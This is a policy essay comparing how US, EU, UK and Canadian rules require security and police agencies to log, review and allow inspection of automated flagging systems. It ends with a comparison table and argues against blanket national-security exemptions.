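The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the change removes guardrails and that the memorandum respects constitutional rights in words only. The new policy will determine whether the guardrails are gone for good. The memorandum does offer a basis for a decent policy, because it requires AI systems to be "controllable". It defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An agency that doesn't know whether its flags proved correct would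 struggle to meet that definition.

Contracts must also prevent vendors from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule is meant to keep companies from disabling tools that soldiers depend on, but an agency that enforces it will also know which version of a system raised a flag. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for respecting privacy law and civil liberties, but the memorandum gives no one else a way to hold them to it. It creates no right that a person could enforce in court and gives inspectors no new powers.

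### Britain and Canada

Britain wrote the Law Enforcement Directive into its own law while it was still an EU member. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, lists the same six operations as the directive that police systems must log. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the list but removed the duty to log a justification when somebody consults or discloses data. Police still have to log the date and time and, as far as possible, who consulted or disclosed the data.

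The government reasoned that officers had to enter the justification by hand, and that anyone misusing a database was unlikely to type the real reason. This is fair for deliberate misuse, but an honest officer's reason is still useful for finding honest mistakes. An entry such as "Same surname as suspect" would help an auditor understand why police stopped the wrong man.

The Act also changed when police may let software alone make significant decisions. They used to need a law that required or authorised such a decision. Now they generally need such a law, or the person's explicit consent, only if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or biometric data that identify someone. For other decisions, they may let software decide if they inform the person and allow them to comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

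The law has become clearer about rubber-stamping. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so an officer's signature is not enough by itself. Police can withhold the safeguards where this is necessary to protect an investigation or national security, but then a person must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, even though the suspect may not find out.

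Britain's intelligence services have separate, looser data-protection rules. These don't list operations that must be logged, though the services must be able to establish the precise details of their processing. The 2025 Act lets ministers place some police work under the same rules when police and intelligence services process data jointly for national security, so the exemption can also cover police forces.

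Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. A department first fills in a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The department must publish this assessment, document the system's decisions and monitor outcomes. It must also keep the right to examine and test purchased software for an audit.

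On paper, this is closer to a decision record than anything in M-25-21, but the directive as first issued excluded national security systems. The word "decision" is also open to interpretation. When an officer targets a passenger for examination, the border agency could argue that it has only chosen where to look and has not yet decided anything about that person. Canada has a strong inspector in NSIRA, which can examine national-security work across the government, but missing documents hampered its review of passenger targeting.

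### The argument for exemption

The case for exempting security agencies from these duties usually runs something like this:

1. People who know how a system works can evade it.
2. Logging, review and inspection spread that knowledge.
3. No narrower rule would protect the secret.
4. The danger is greater than the harm from the errors that the duties would correct.

Smugglers gain nothing from learning that an agency records its officers' reasons, or that a third of its flags last year were wrong, though they can evade its flagging criteria if they know them.

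An agency can log its decisions without spreading this knowledge, because outsiders cannot read a log on a classified computer unless it leaks. Nobody should assume a government file is safe, since the US government disclosed in 2015 that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. But the agency must already store its criteria and the names of the people it watches to run the software, and a thief who has those learns little more from the reviewer's reasons or the result of a search. If the reasons would identify an informant, the record can refer to a separate file.

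Existing laws suggest that a narrower exemption is possible. Under the *Ligue des droits humains* judgment, a court can see everything, while the passenger gets a general explanation and may never see the evidence if state security is at risk. The Law Enforcement Directive lets police refuse access if they document why. British police can keep an automated decision from a suspect if a human reconsiders it. These arrangements may work badly in practice, but each keeps a secret from the person affected without abolishing the record or the review.

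Weighing the danger of exposure against the harm from errors requires knowing how many errors there are and how serious they are, and an exempt agency need not collect that information. The agency may be right that exposure would be disastrous and that it makes few mistakes, but the exemption prevents anyone from checking the second claim, so others must take it on trust.

Agencies also have arguments that don't depend on secrecy, such as the need for speed. A soldier or a border guard can't always wait for a second opinion, so it is reasonable to let review follow the action in an emergency. The US surveillance court's emergency exception for the NSA's phone records let the agency search first and report afterwards. But speed is a poor reason to keep no log, because software writes one in a fraction of a second.

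European governments also point out that national security is their own responsibility. This explains why EU law doesn't cover it, but it only determines who should write the rules. Any national parliament could impose the same duties on its intelligence service.

Some secret agencies probably already have strict internal rules, and this is the most plausible argument against legally requiring them to keep records. But the requirement would add little work for those agencies, and an inspector could confirm that they follow their rules. The NSA's phone-records programme also had strict rules, and it still breached them every day.

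The argument still justifies exempting agencies from publishing criteria, from telling people about a flag while an investigation is under way, and from reviewing every flag in advance when there is no time. It doesn't justify exempting them from keeping a record or showing it to a cleared inspector. A few tools may be so sensitive that even these steps are too risky, and for those a senior official could grant a written waiver that expires. NSPM-11 already uses waivers this way for a different purpose. Agency heads who keep working with a company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policy need a waiver of at most one year, and they must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days.

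### The rules side by side

None of these regimes clearly requires an agency to record, for every flag, whether it turned out to be right.

| Regime | What agencies must log or document | Who must review | Who may inspect | Who or what is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU police data | Six operations on personal data, with reasons for consulting and disclosing it | A person, unless a law with safeguards allows full automation | Independent data-protection authority | National security and other activities outside EU law |
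| EU passenger data | Data operations; all processing before the flight, including the human review | A person, for every match | Data-protection officer, supervisory authority, courts | The person's own access to evidence, where state security is at risk |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | Trained overseers; two people for remote face matches, with exceptions for police and borders | National market-surveillance authorities | Exclusively military, defence or national-security uses; probably hand-written rules |
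| US civilian agencies (M-25-21) | Tests, impact assessments and monitoring of high-impact uses | Trained staff, with a route for appeals | Budget office; inspectors general and GAO | National security systems; limited pilots; uses with a waiver |
| US national security systems (NSPM-11) | Unknown until the new policy is public | Unknown, though commanders and agency heads remain accountable | Existing oversight bodies, with no new powers | All of these systems are exempt from M-25-21 |
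| UK police | Six operations, without reasons since the 2025 Act | A person, on request, or afterwards if police withheld the safeguards | ICO | National security; some joint work with intelligence services |
| Canadian federal departments | Impact assessment, decisions and outcomes | A person, at the two highest impact levels | Treasury Board; NSIRA for national-security work | National security systems, in the directive as first issued |
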